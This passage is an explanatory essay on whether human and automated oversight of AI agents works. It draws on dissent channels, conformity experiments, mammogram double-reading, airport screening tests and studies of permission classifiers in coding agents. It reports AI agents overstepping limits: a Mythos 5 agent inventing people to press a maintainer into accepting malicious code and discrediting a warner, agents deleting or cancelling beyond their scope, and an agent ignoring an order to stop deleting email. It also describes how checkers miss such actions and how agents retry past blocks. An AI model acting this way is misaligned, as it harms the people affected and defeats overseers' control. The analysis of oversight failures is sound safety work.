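| Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, expert panel | 2 requests in nine years, both rejected | 47 days allowed after acceptance |

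Low use of a dissent channel is hard to interpret. Berndt and Holzer point out that most dissent at the State Department happens in ordinary meetings and memos, which is where it should happen. Low use is less reassuring at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had barely advertised its channel. Its former leaders said staff rarely used the channel because they could easily reach them directly. But contractors, who outnumbered staff and had no such access, hardly used the channel either, though it was open to them.

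It is also hard to tell how much the messages achieve. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) finds that the few publicly known messages rarely changed policy. The exception is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some credit with helping bring about the 1995 peace agreement. Berndt and Holzer reply that dissents often shape later thinking or change a timetable without reversing a policy. The recent messages that would support this claim are still classified, and Holzer used to oversee the channel. A message against dismantling USAID prompted congressional inquiries, according to *The Foreign Service Journal* (2026), but the government closed the agency anyway.

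The NRC's record is easier to examine because the agency publishes some of its case files. In 2019 an employee's dissent about reactor fuel failed at first but led to several changes on appeal. Dissenters do not always want more caution. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a case in which a panel agreed with a staff member who thought the agency had cited a Nebraska plant for violations without justification.

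Dissenters often report being penalized for speaking up. In 1978 a State Department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer who had used the Dissent Channel repeatedly. It cleared Purcell's file but did not punish the ambassador. After the ambassador to Ireland retaliated against two subordinates in 1994, she received a formal reprimand and kept her job. At the NRC, every respondent to a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey, 75% of respondents who had used non-concurrence said it had led to a worse performance rating.

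These surveys covered few people and recorded beliefs about reprisals, not proven cases, but the belief alone is enough to deter the next person. In a 2015 survey of the whole NRC, 20% of respondents did not think they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. One senior manager who filed a dissent, Troy Pruett, complained that executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs". The State Department's written promise has changed little. Its *Post Organization* (2026) still says that staff overseas may dissent "without fear of pressure or penalty".

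Speeding up the process could help dissenters as well as managers, depending on what gets cut. An NRC directive (2023) added a rapid route and new time goals. In June 2025, former commissioners and staff were still discussing how to improve the process at a workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The agency revised the programme again in March 2026 to reduce the time each dissent takes, as part of a wider drive for faster licensing, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Most dissenters surveyed in 2018 cared more about whether the process worked than about how long it took. A manager who skips the panel will answer sooner, but the dissenter loses the only people in the process who form a separate view.

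Delays of this length make a dissent channel more useful for disputing standing arrangements than single actions. An AI agent that repeats a harmful action ten times a day will repeat it 2,000 times during a 200-day review. A case manager at NaviHealth, however, could have used such a channel to challenge the 1% target, which affected every patient's case that year.

### Stopping work at once

Some industrial sites give workers a veto called stop-work authority. A single worker's objection halts the job, and the discussion comes afterwards. US federal rules now require offshore oil and gas operators to let everyone on site stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the site decides that the danger is absent, and the operator must record that decision in writing.

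Letting any one person stop the job makes catching a danger much more likely if people notice different things. If each of 20 workers has an independent 10% chance of spotting a danger, at least one of them spots it 88% of the time. But if each also has an independent 1% chance of wrongly stopping a safe job, the job stops needlessly 18% of the time. That is one reason to restrict the power to serious and immediate dangers. Another solution is to make false alarms less disruptive. On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who pulls the cord summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader cannot clear the problem before the car reaches the end of that stage.

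Stop-work authority still depends on someone recognising the danger. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority under company policy in April 2010, when a blowout killed 11 of them. A pressure test had shown that oil and gas could get into the well, but the crew and BP's supervisors accepted a mistaken explanation for the readings. The people who might have objected had all heard the same explanation, so if one missed the danger, the others were more likely to miss it too.

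For an AI agent, the equivalent is a pause button that anyone affected can press but only someone other than the agent's user can release. It would suit a database deletion, which can usually wait an hour, but would be a poor fit for a hospital alarm, because stopping one is dangerous.

### What one ally can do

People hesitate to object alone, even when they have a safe way to do it. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one of the people in each group were working for Asch, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them on about 37% of those rounds, although people judging alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. In a 2023 replication by Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader, the figure was 33%, and it fell to 25% when correct answers earned money.

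When one other person gave the right answer, participants followed the majority only a quarter as often as when they had no ally. Most participants also said what they saw when the other dissenter gave an answer even more wrong than the majority's. But when an ally joined the majority partway through, participants began conforming about as much as those who had never had one. An organisation that invites dissent and then abandons the first dissenter may see the same result.

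Allies reduce conformity more when they could plausibly know the answer. In 1971 Vernon Allen and John Levine gave some participants an ally who wore very thick glasses and had visibly failed an eye test. This ally reduced conformity, but less than an ally with normal sight did.

Dissent can also improve how a group thinks. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared the effects of a person who really disagreed and a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue the other side (*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, 2001). Real disagreement led to more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to believe the assigned position. A devil's advocate may still be better than no dissenter. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate's critique than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

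These results apply only partly to a person reviewing an AI's actions. Asch's participants could see the right answer but needed the courage to give it. Most of the testers in Anthropic's planted-command experiment seem not to have noticed the danger, so an ally who offered only moral support would have helped them little.

Adults also feel less social pressure from machines. When Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment in 2018 with three small robots as the majority, adults did not conform, although children aged seven to nine did. People defer to an AI system mainly because they take its answer as information, so a useful ally needs independent information. A second crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's cockpit experiments, perhaps because both people were watching the same aid.

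Asch's findings apply more directly to the people around the AI system. If an overseer wants to reject an agent's proposal but a manager, a client and three colleagues want it approved, one colleague who says "I'm not sure either" could matter a great deal. Organisations might also ask a second AI system to argue against the first. Nemeth's result suggests this may help only modestly, because the second system is an assigned devil's advocate. However, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues found in 2024 that a language model in this role could help groups judge when to rely on an AI recommendation.

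### How much does a second reviewer catch?

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors, like the pair checking face matches in the previous section, together miss 16% if either can stop an action and their mistakes are unrelated. If their mistakes tend to coincide, the share is higher. Writing *m* for each reviewer's chance of missing an error and *ρ* for the correlation between their misses (0 if unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), the share that both miss is

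*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

| Correlation | Errors both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 70% |
| 1 | 40% | 100% |

The last column shows what the organisation gets by paying for a second reviewer. The second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first missed, and those errors are hard to see.

In the earlier example of an approver's incentives, one action in 1,000 was harmful and cost $5,000, and a check cost 50 cents. A first reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions saves an average of $3 per action. A second reviewer with the same catch rate saves another $1.20 if the two reviewers' misses are independent, 60 cents if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and nothing if the correlation is 1. Above a correlation of about 0.58, the second check costs more than it saves. False alarms add to the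 cost. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of good actions and their mistakes are unrelated, together they stop nearly 10%.

Showing a second reviewer the first one's verdict can easily make their errors more correlated. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the supposed AI rating was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

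Two reviewers can each become less careful when they know the other will also check. If each misses 60% of errors instead of 40%, together they miss 36% when their misses are independent, which is only slightly better than the 40% missed by one careful reviewer. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 48%, which is worse.

An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent has a similar weakness, even if it never sees the agent's verdict. It can catch the agent's chance slips, such as a mistyped folder name, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that comes from something the model learned wrongly, because it learned the same thing. Using a different model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer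 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because some parts of the task were hard for everyone. Different reviewers may likewise miss the same problems, so giving a reviewer different evidence may matter more than choosing a different reviewer. For example, a copy of the agent's model that sees a list of the files the agent is about to delete may catch a mistake that another company's model would miss if it saw only the agent's summary.

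A second reviewer may add little even when its misses are only weakly correlated with the first's. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the testers added almost nothing to the classifier, although the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's works out at only about 0.09.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening provides unusually good measurements of what a second reviewer adds. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. In 2008, Paul Taylor and Henry Potts combined earlier studies and found that adding a second reader with this kind of arbitration increased the number of cancers detected by between 2% and 15% and reduced the number of women called back by between 4% and 8%. Arbitration lets a second reader improve both because a single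 objection leads to a closer look instead of deciding the outcome.

The gain in detection is much smaller than the independent case above suggests. If two independent readers each missed 40% of errors, together they would catch 84%, up from 60% for one reader. Radiologists miss a smaller share of cancers than that, which leaves less to gain, and they tend to miss the same faint ones. English screening centres tried having the second reader go through each batch in a different order, so that the two readers would not be tired at the same point. In a trial with nearly 1.2 million women, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) found that this made no difference to detection.

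An AI system makes a better second reader than that history might suggest. In Karin Dembrower and colleagues' 2023 study of 55,581 women in Sweden, one radiologist and an AI system together found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. All three together found 269, so adding a second radiologist to the first and the AI found eight more cancers, or about 3%.

The largest randomised trial, MASAI, covered about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest scores, all with access to the AI's findings. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In results published in 2025, screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. In the full results, published in January 2026, screening caught 80.5% of cancers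 with AI support and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the comparison group. Many of these had been missed at the earlier screening. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI support was not worse. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

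In MASAI, the radiologists saw the AI's score and still did well, which seems to contradict Dratsch's experiment. The most likely reason for the difference is that the AI was usually right in MASAI, whereas Dratsch's team deliberately made some ratings wrong. The students in Skitka's study also did better overall with an aid that was usually right.

Researchers can also count the cancers that each screening arrangement missed, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years. Most overseers of AI agents lack this kind of later evidence about what they missed.

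### An outsider refuses an agent

In July 2026 the maintainer of a public open-source project, who had no connection to an AI agent's operators, refused a harmful change the agent had proposed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had given agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The proposed change was the most serious case. The agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it.

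The maintainer had most of what an approval-only overseer lacks. The change could not enter the project without approval, and the maintainer had a real ally and no employer who wanted the change accepted. SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student in Texas warned the maintainer that the proposed code was malicious, and that the agent tried to discredit him from another fake account. The agent was in effect building an Asch majority out of invented people and trying to remove the one person who broke its unanimity. A reviewer who counts supporters online can no longer assume that each one is a separate, real person.

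AISI does not treat the refusal as proof that human review is enough. It found no resulting real-world harm, but said the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One refusal does not show how often reviewers would catch such a change, and nobody knows how many other maintainers would have accepted this one. AISI also cautions that it saw few such events, and that its test conditions differ from those in which companies offer these models to the public.

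The incident is another reason to be careful about using AI systems to review one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind, even though each agent was supposed to make a separate attempt. If a reviewing agent can read what the agent under review has written, it may adopt that agent's plan as well as its mistakes.

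AISI detected the activity only afterwards, through unusual network traffic. It is now tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It also planned to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident, since an institute that investigates its own mistake has a conflict of interest.

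### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

A reviewer with separate evidence can still go along with the people who want approval. The US aviation regulator lets some of Boeing's own employees certify aircraft on its behalf. A congressional investigation into the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, reported in 2020 that 39% of those who answered a 2016 internal Boeing survey had felt undue pressure in that role. Dissent channels can also lack independence. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach note that the Department of Energy may appoint a contractor's senior manager to make the first decision on a dissent by the contractor's own staff, although the dissenter can appeal to the department.

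Even an official watchdog can act against a dissenter. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told congressional offices that the agency was ignoring the danger a dam failure posed to a reactor downstream. His superiors complained to the agency's inspector general, whose office is partly responsible for protecting whistleblowers. The inspector general referred Criscione for criminal prosecution, but the prosecutor declined to bring a case.

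There is experimental evidence that changing who chooses and pays a reviewer makes the reviews more honest. In Gujarat, India, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial at 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the trial does not show which mattered most.

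## Can the approval step be made to work?

Few organisations will hire an independent auditor for every AI agent, so most proposals try to improve the approval step itself. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues list many of these proposals, from forced delays to planted errors, but test none of them. Other researchers have tried several, including at airports, where staff search X-ray images for weapons that hardly ever appear.

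### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

People lean towards an answer they have already seen, so an obvious remedy is to make overseers commit to their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two milder measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI chose the right ingredient three times in four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

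When the system was wrong, participants followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles raised the share of correct answers on these questions from 8% to 27%. People working without the system got 49% of the same questions right, so the obstacles recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

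This is weaker support for view-first review than it looks. The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so answering first may work no better than waiting. Participants who faced an obstacle scored 57% overall, compared with 56% for those who did not. The obstacles must therefore have reduced accuracy when the system was right, from about 72% to 67%.

A trial with doctors found no benefit from having them make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI system was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, each sound also came with a picture of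 a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning. Half of the physicians saw the system's answer before giving their own. The other half first classified each sound without help, then saw the system's answer and could change their own.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The system was always wrong in the last block and only two answers were possible, so participants were wrong exactly when they agreed with it. The view-first group agreed with it on 48% of those sounds and the other group on 35%. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected benefit.

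As the system failed, participants in the view-first group gave up some of their correct initial answers after seeing it disagree. The group's initial answers did not become less accurate, but participants' confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the machine. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and only 18 reported it when asked directly.

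More than a third of the trial's "physicians" were final-year medical students, and none of the participants could examine a patient. Few real systems fall to 0% within 40 cases, as the one in the trial did. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could account for part of the decline.

Other evidence supports having overseers judge first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both lay people and clinicians deferred more when they saw an AI system's suggestion before forming their own judgement. The two findings are compatible if an AI's answer sways people whenever they see it while they can still revise their own. In that case, a better design, which neither experiment tested, might keep the overseer's first answer and send any disagreement to someone else, as breast-screening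 centres do when two readers differ.

The remedy also takes a lot of work to apply to agents. Before seeing the agent's delete command, a user could list the branches that should be deleted, and any mismatch would stand out. But a user who did this for a hundred commands a day would be doing much of the agent's planning by hand.

### Fewer and larger decisions

An overseer with an hour to review 120 requests has 30 seconds for each. With ten requests, the overseer has six minutes for each, enough to open the files, read the log or ask a colleague. Designers can reduce the number of requests by asking people to approve whole plans, grouping related actions into one review, or interrupting only for actions that are risky or hard to reverse.

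Commercial agents already sort requests this way. OpenAI's web agent Operator has three levels of caution: it asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for confirmation or hand control back to a person, who can change the details of the action or supply missing context. Handing back control lets the person override the agent as well as veto the action. Singapore's model framework for agents recommends human checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any limits the user has set.

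Sorting helps only if it sends the overseer enough of the harmful requests. An overseer might catch 15% of harmful requests when spending 30 seconds on each, and 60% when spending six minutes. If the sorting passes on 80% of the harmful requests, the overall catch rate is 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. If it passes on fewer than a quarter, the overseer would catch more by reviewing all 120 requests at 30 seconds each.

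Sorting also makes harmful requests less rare among those that people see. If the share rises from one in 120 to one in ten, harm becomes common enough for people to expect it. This should help them catch it, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

However, extra time does not help an overseer who does not use it or lacks the evidence needed to decide. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on ten requests caught no more overreach than people who decided on eighteen. The supervised Operator runs described earlier did worst on the traps where the agent stopped to ask. No published figures show how many harmful actions the OpenAI and Amazon schemes catch in ordinary use.

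Reversibility is often easier to judge than risk, and engineers can make more actions reversible. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, most deletions no longer need approval, and the overseer can concentrate on outgoing emails and payments. Grouped review also suits reversible work, because the overseer sees the finished batch and can undo it.

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which is some evidence for having people approve plans. But a later step can depart from a sound plan, as in the invoice example, so a person or software still has to compare each action with the plan.

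Overseers seem to prefer selective checking. Faas and colleagues report that the workshop participants who found it frustrating to check all 82 of the AI system's grades were more positive about studying where it tended to award unearned marks and about focusing on borderline answers. The workshops did not measure whether those approaches caught more errors.

### Planted errors that test the overseer

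Airports routinely plant fake threats to check whether screeners are paying attention. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Software added the image of a gun, knife, bomb or other forbidden item to the scans of 2.9% of real bags. When a screener pressed the alarm button, the software immediately showed whether the item was fake.

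In nearly 1,200 covert tests, screeners who spotted more of the planted images were also more likely to stop auditors who tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint. The study does not show that planting images makes screeners catch more real threats, although feedback and more frequent targets both helped people find targets in laboratory searches.

Scoring a reviewer fairly takes many tests. If an employer plants 20 harmful commands and a reviewer catches three, the measured catch rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If a colleague catches six, the rate is 30%, with an interval from about 12% to 54%. The employer cannot tell from these results which reviewer is better.

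Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. They found that reliability grew with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

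By this formula, 20 plants give a reliability of only about 0.32. It takes about 170 to reach 0.8, the minimum Buser and colleagues recommend before a score affects someone's job.

At the airport's rate of planting, 100 tests require about 3,450 real requests. A person who handles 120 requests a day would need nearly six working weeks, by which time the score would be a poor measure of that person's current attention. A team of ten would produce 100 results in three days, so planted errors can show whether an approval process works sooner than they can show whether one employee does. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed plants to trigger a break or retraining. A break after one miss does little harm, but retraining should wait for more evidence, because even a reviewer who catches 80% of errors misses one in five.

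*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) explains another flaw in counting only catches. A screener can raise the score just by suspecting bags more readily, so the employer also needs the false alarm rate.

Planted test cases must also look real. In one study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic, so some may have learned to spot the editing. A planted command that deletes everything on the computer has the same problem, and it would not show whether a reviewer can catch a reasonable-looking command aimed at the wrong folder.

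Planting itself adds fairly little work. At the airport's rate, a person has about 3% more alarming items to deal with. The employer must make sure that a planted action can never run, even if someone approves it, as Anthropic did by changing only the text its testers saw.

### Tracking time and refusals

Employers could instead look for signs of fading attention in data they already have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time drops while the approval rate stays the same, whether refusals become rarer as the work gets harder, and whether a reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. The last, which is their own proposal, seems the most promising, because asking to see the list of files is part of checking, whereas a slow approval may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted.

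When refusals are rare, their absence is weak evidence that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. A reviewer who steadily refuses 3% of requests still has about a 5% chance of refusing none of the next 100. In a department of 40 such reviewers, about two would refuse none of their next 100 requests without any change in attention.

The measures also lose their meaning once reviewers must meet them. If an employer requires 30 seconds per request, reviewers can leave each request open while they answer email. If the employer expects refusals, they can reject a few harmless requests. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

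Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers' decisions is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. That can make review worse, as when Cigna's scorecards rewarded doctors' speed and NaviHealth's targets discouraged staff from departing from a prediction. A record of refusals can reveal inattention, but managers could also use it to identify employees who say no. Reporting results by team, or showing each reviewer's results only to that reviewer, would reduce that risk. There is no good evidence yet that such tracking makes people catch more errors.

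### Breaks, rotation and separate roles

European airport rules let a screener inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser's experiments suggest the limit may be stricter than necessary. In a laboratory, screeners who worked for an hour straight performed as well as those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes, although the long session may have been more stressful. In a four-month field study at a European airport, screeners worked in a quiet remote room for up to an hour. They detected fewer threats over time only when they had many images to inspect per minute.

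The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a similar pattern at ordinary checkpoints, where detection under a high workload fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. So a company that schedules breaks but keeps sending its reviewers two requests a minute may gain little. Buser suggests sessions of 30 to 40 minutes could be reasonable for baggage screening. That may be too long for programmers, who review an agent's requests while trying to get other work done.

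Rotating reviewers has a drawback when the task depends on context. A fresh baggage screener can judge the next suitcase as well as the previous screener could, but someone who takes over supervising a coding agent after three hours doesn't know what the user asked for or which warnings have already come up. Handovers would need a written record of both. Rotating reviewers back to doing the work without AI may help them keep the skills they need to judge the AI's work.

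Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the overseer neither benefit from approval nor have a productivity target that discourages scrutiny. This proposal is the most likely to help reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who reports to the security department, for example, can turn down a deployment without missing a deadline of their own. The trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports the general idea, although it changed several things at once. Separating the user and overseer roles requires a second salary and adds some delay, and a programmer working alone cannot do it.

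### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic has responded by taking most approvals away from the user. Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). People set the limits, such as which servers and code repositories to trust and which actions to forbid, and a classifier applies them.

According to Anthropic, the classifier does not check reading files or editing files inside the project. For most other actions, a fast filter blocks anything doubtful and a slower stage rechecks what the filter blocked. The slower stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overreach. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions. A tired user makes the same trade, with much worse results.

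In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) wants a tidy proposal but may not want the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

The main argument for the classifier is that people do badly at the same job. It caught far more of the planted commands than the paid testers did, and its performance did not decline over long sessions. Outside firms have also tested it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks, ten times each, that hid instructions in material the agent would read, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the classifier, however, because Anthropic's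 latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own, with only 0.09% succeeding when there were no permission checks.

An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), produced a much worse result. It gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up files without being told exactly which ones. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. The classifier never saw edits to project files, which made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something. Agents sometimes turned to such edits when the usual command was unavailable. Of the actions it did see, the classifier missed 70% of the oversteps and blocked 32% of the permitted actions. Ji and colleagues note that their tasks differ fundamentally from ordinary use, so the 81% does not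 contradict Anthropic's 17%.

Later versions had the same weakness. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the 128 tasks in November on newer releases of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. The checkers blocked permitted actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so the results gave no clear evidence that they could tell the two apart on these tasks.

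The reason was that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allows it to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't include that limit. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

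| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Switching to a stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. When the agents themselves saw the stated limits and repeated all the tasks, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Clear limits therefore helped both by guiding the agent and by giving the checker something to enforce.

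This supports having people set the limits, but it doesn't show that they can. Yang and colleagues took the sentences stating the limits from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. In Yan's experiment, ordinary people who wrote their own standing rules blocked less overreach than people who decided on each action. A user may not realise that a colleague's files match the same ticket numbers until the agent is about to delete them. A good system would ask about the limits at that moment, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how often it would need to ask.

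Some forbidden actions were still approved even when the limits were clear. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually citing their small scale or reversibility. A product that behaves this way treats the user's limit as one consideration among several, so it does not give the user a veto.

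Deciding what the checker should be able to read is a harder design problem. Claude Code's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a web page can sway the classifier. But a command to cancel job 4127 doesn't show whose job it is. Yang and colleagues ran a common test procedure with nine models, and checkers with stated limits missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they could not see earlier results and 4% when they could. Giving the checker a verified record of who owns each job might provide the information it needs without exposing it to attack.

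The checker may also share the agent's blind spots. In the November tests, each product's agent and checker came from the same company, and Qwen Code used the same model for both. Hiding the agent's explanations does not remove errors the two share. Tests by outsiders matter more than usual because the developer that sells the agent also designs the checker, publishes most of the results and gains from fewer interruptions. The ambiguous tasks revealed a gap that was not obvious from Anthropic's published figures.

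Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand instead of using auto mode, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. The advice to review by hand is sensible only if users do it carefully. A user who has let the classifier handle everything for a month may have lost the habit by the time a change to a production database needs review. That user would benefit from the longer review time and fuller evidence that a tiered design provides.

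### Noticing and refusing

| Repair | Does it help people notice? | Does it make refusal safer or more binding? | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Mixed results | No | None for approving agents' actions |
| Fewer, larger decisions | Probably, if the sorting is good | Only if the agent cannot pass the checkpoint | Users reject more plans; catch rates unknown |
| Planted errors | Measures noticing and may improve it | No | Airport screening |
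| Tracking reviewers | Unproven | Can make refusal riskier | Employers use it, with no shown gain in catches |
| Breaks and rotation | Breaks may, under a heavy workload | No | Airport screening, with mixed results |
| Separate roles | Probably, through better incentives | Safer, yes | Pollution audits |
| Classifier with human limits | Replaces most human noticing | Partly | Claude Code sessions, without a fair comparison |

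Fear of losing a job cannot stop a classifier from refusing an action. But its refusals only partly constrain the agent, which may keep trying other routes until it has been blocked three times in a row. If the classifier judged each attempt independently and missed 17% of harmful ones, an agent that kept trying would get a harmful action through before the third block 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, which should lower that figure, but the classifier is not fully consistent. When Yang and colleagues put the same 24 forbidden actions to Claude Code's default checker three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. If nobody is at the screen when the agent reaches the three-block limit, Claude Code ends the process, which does stop the agent.

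Most of the research concerns whether reviewers notice problems, perhaps because a laboratory can measure that quickly. Ensuring that a refusal actually stops the agent is partly ordinary engineering. Singapore's technology regulator recommends, for example, that emergency stops run on a separate system that the agent cannot alter. The safety researcher whose agent went on deleting her email had already noticed the problem and told it to stop, so she needed a stop that worked even when the agent didn't follow her instructions.
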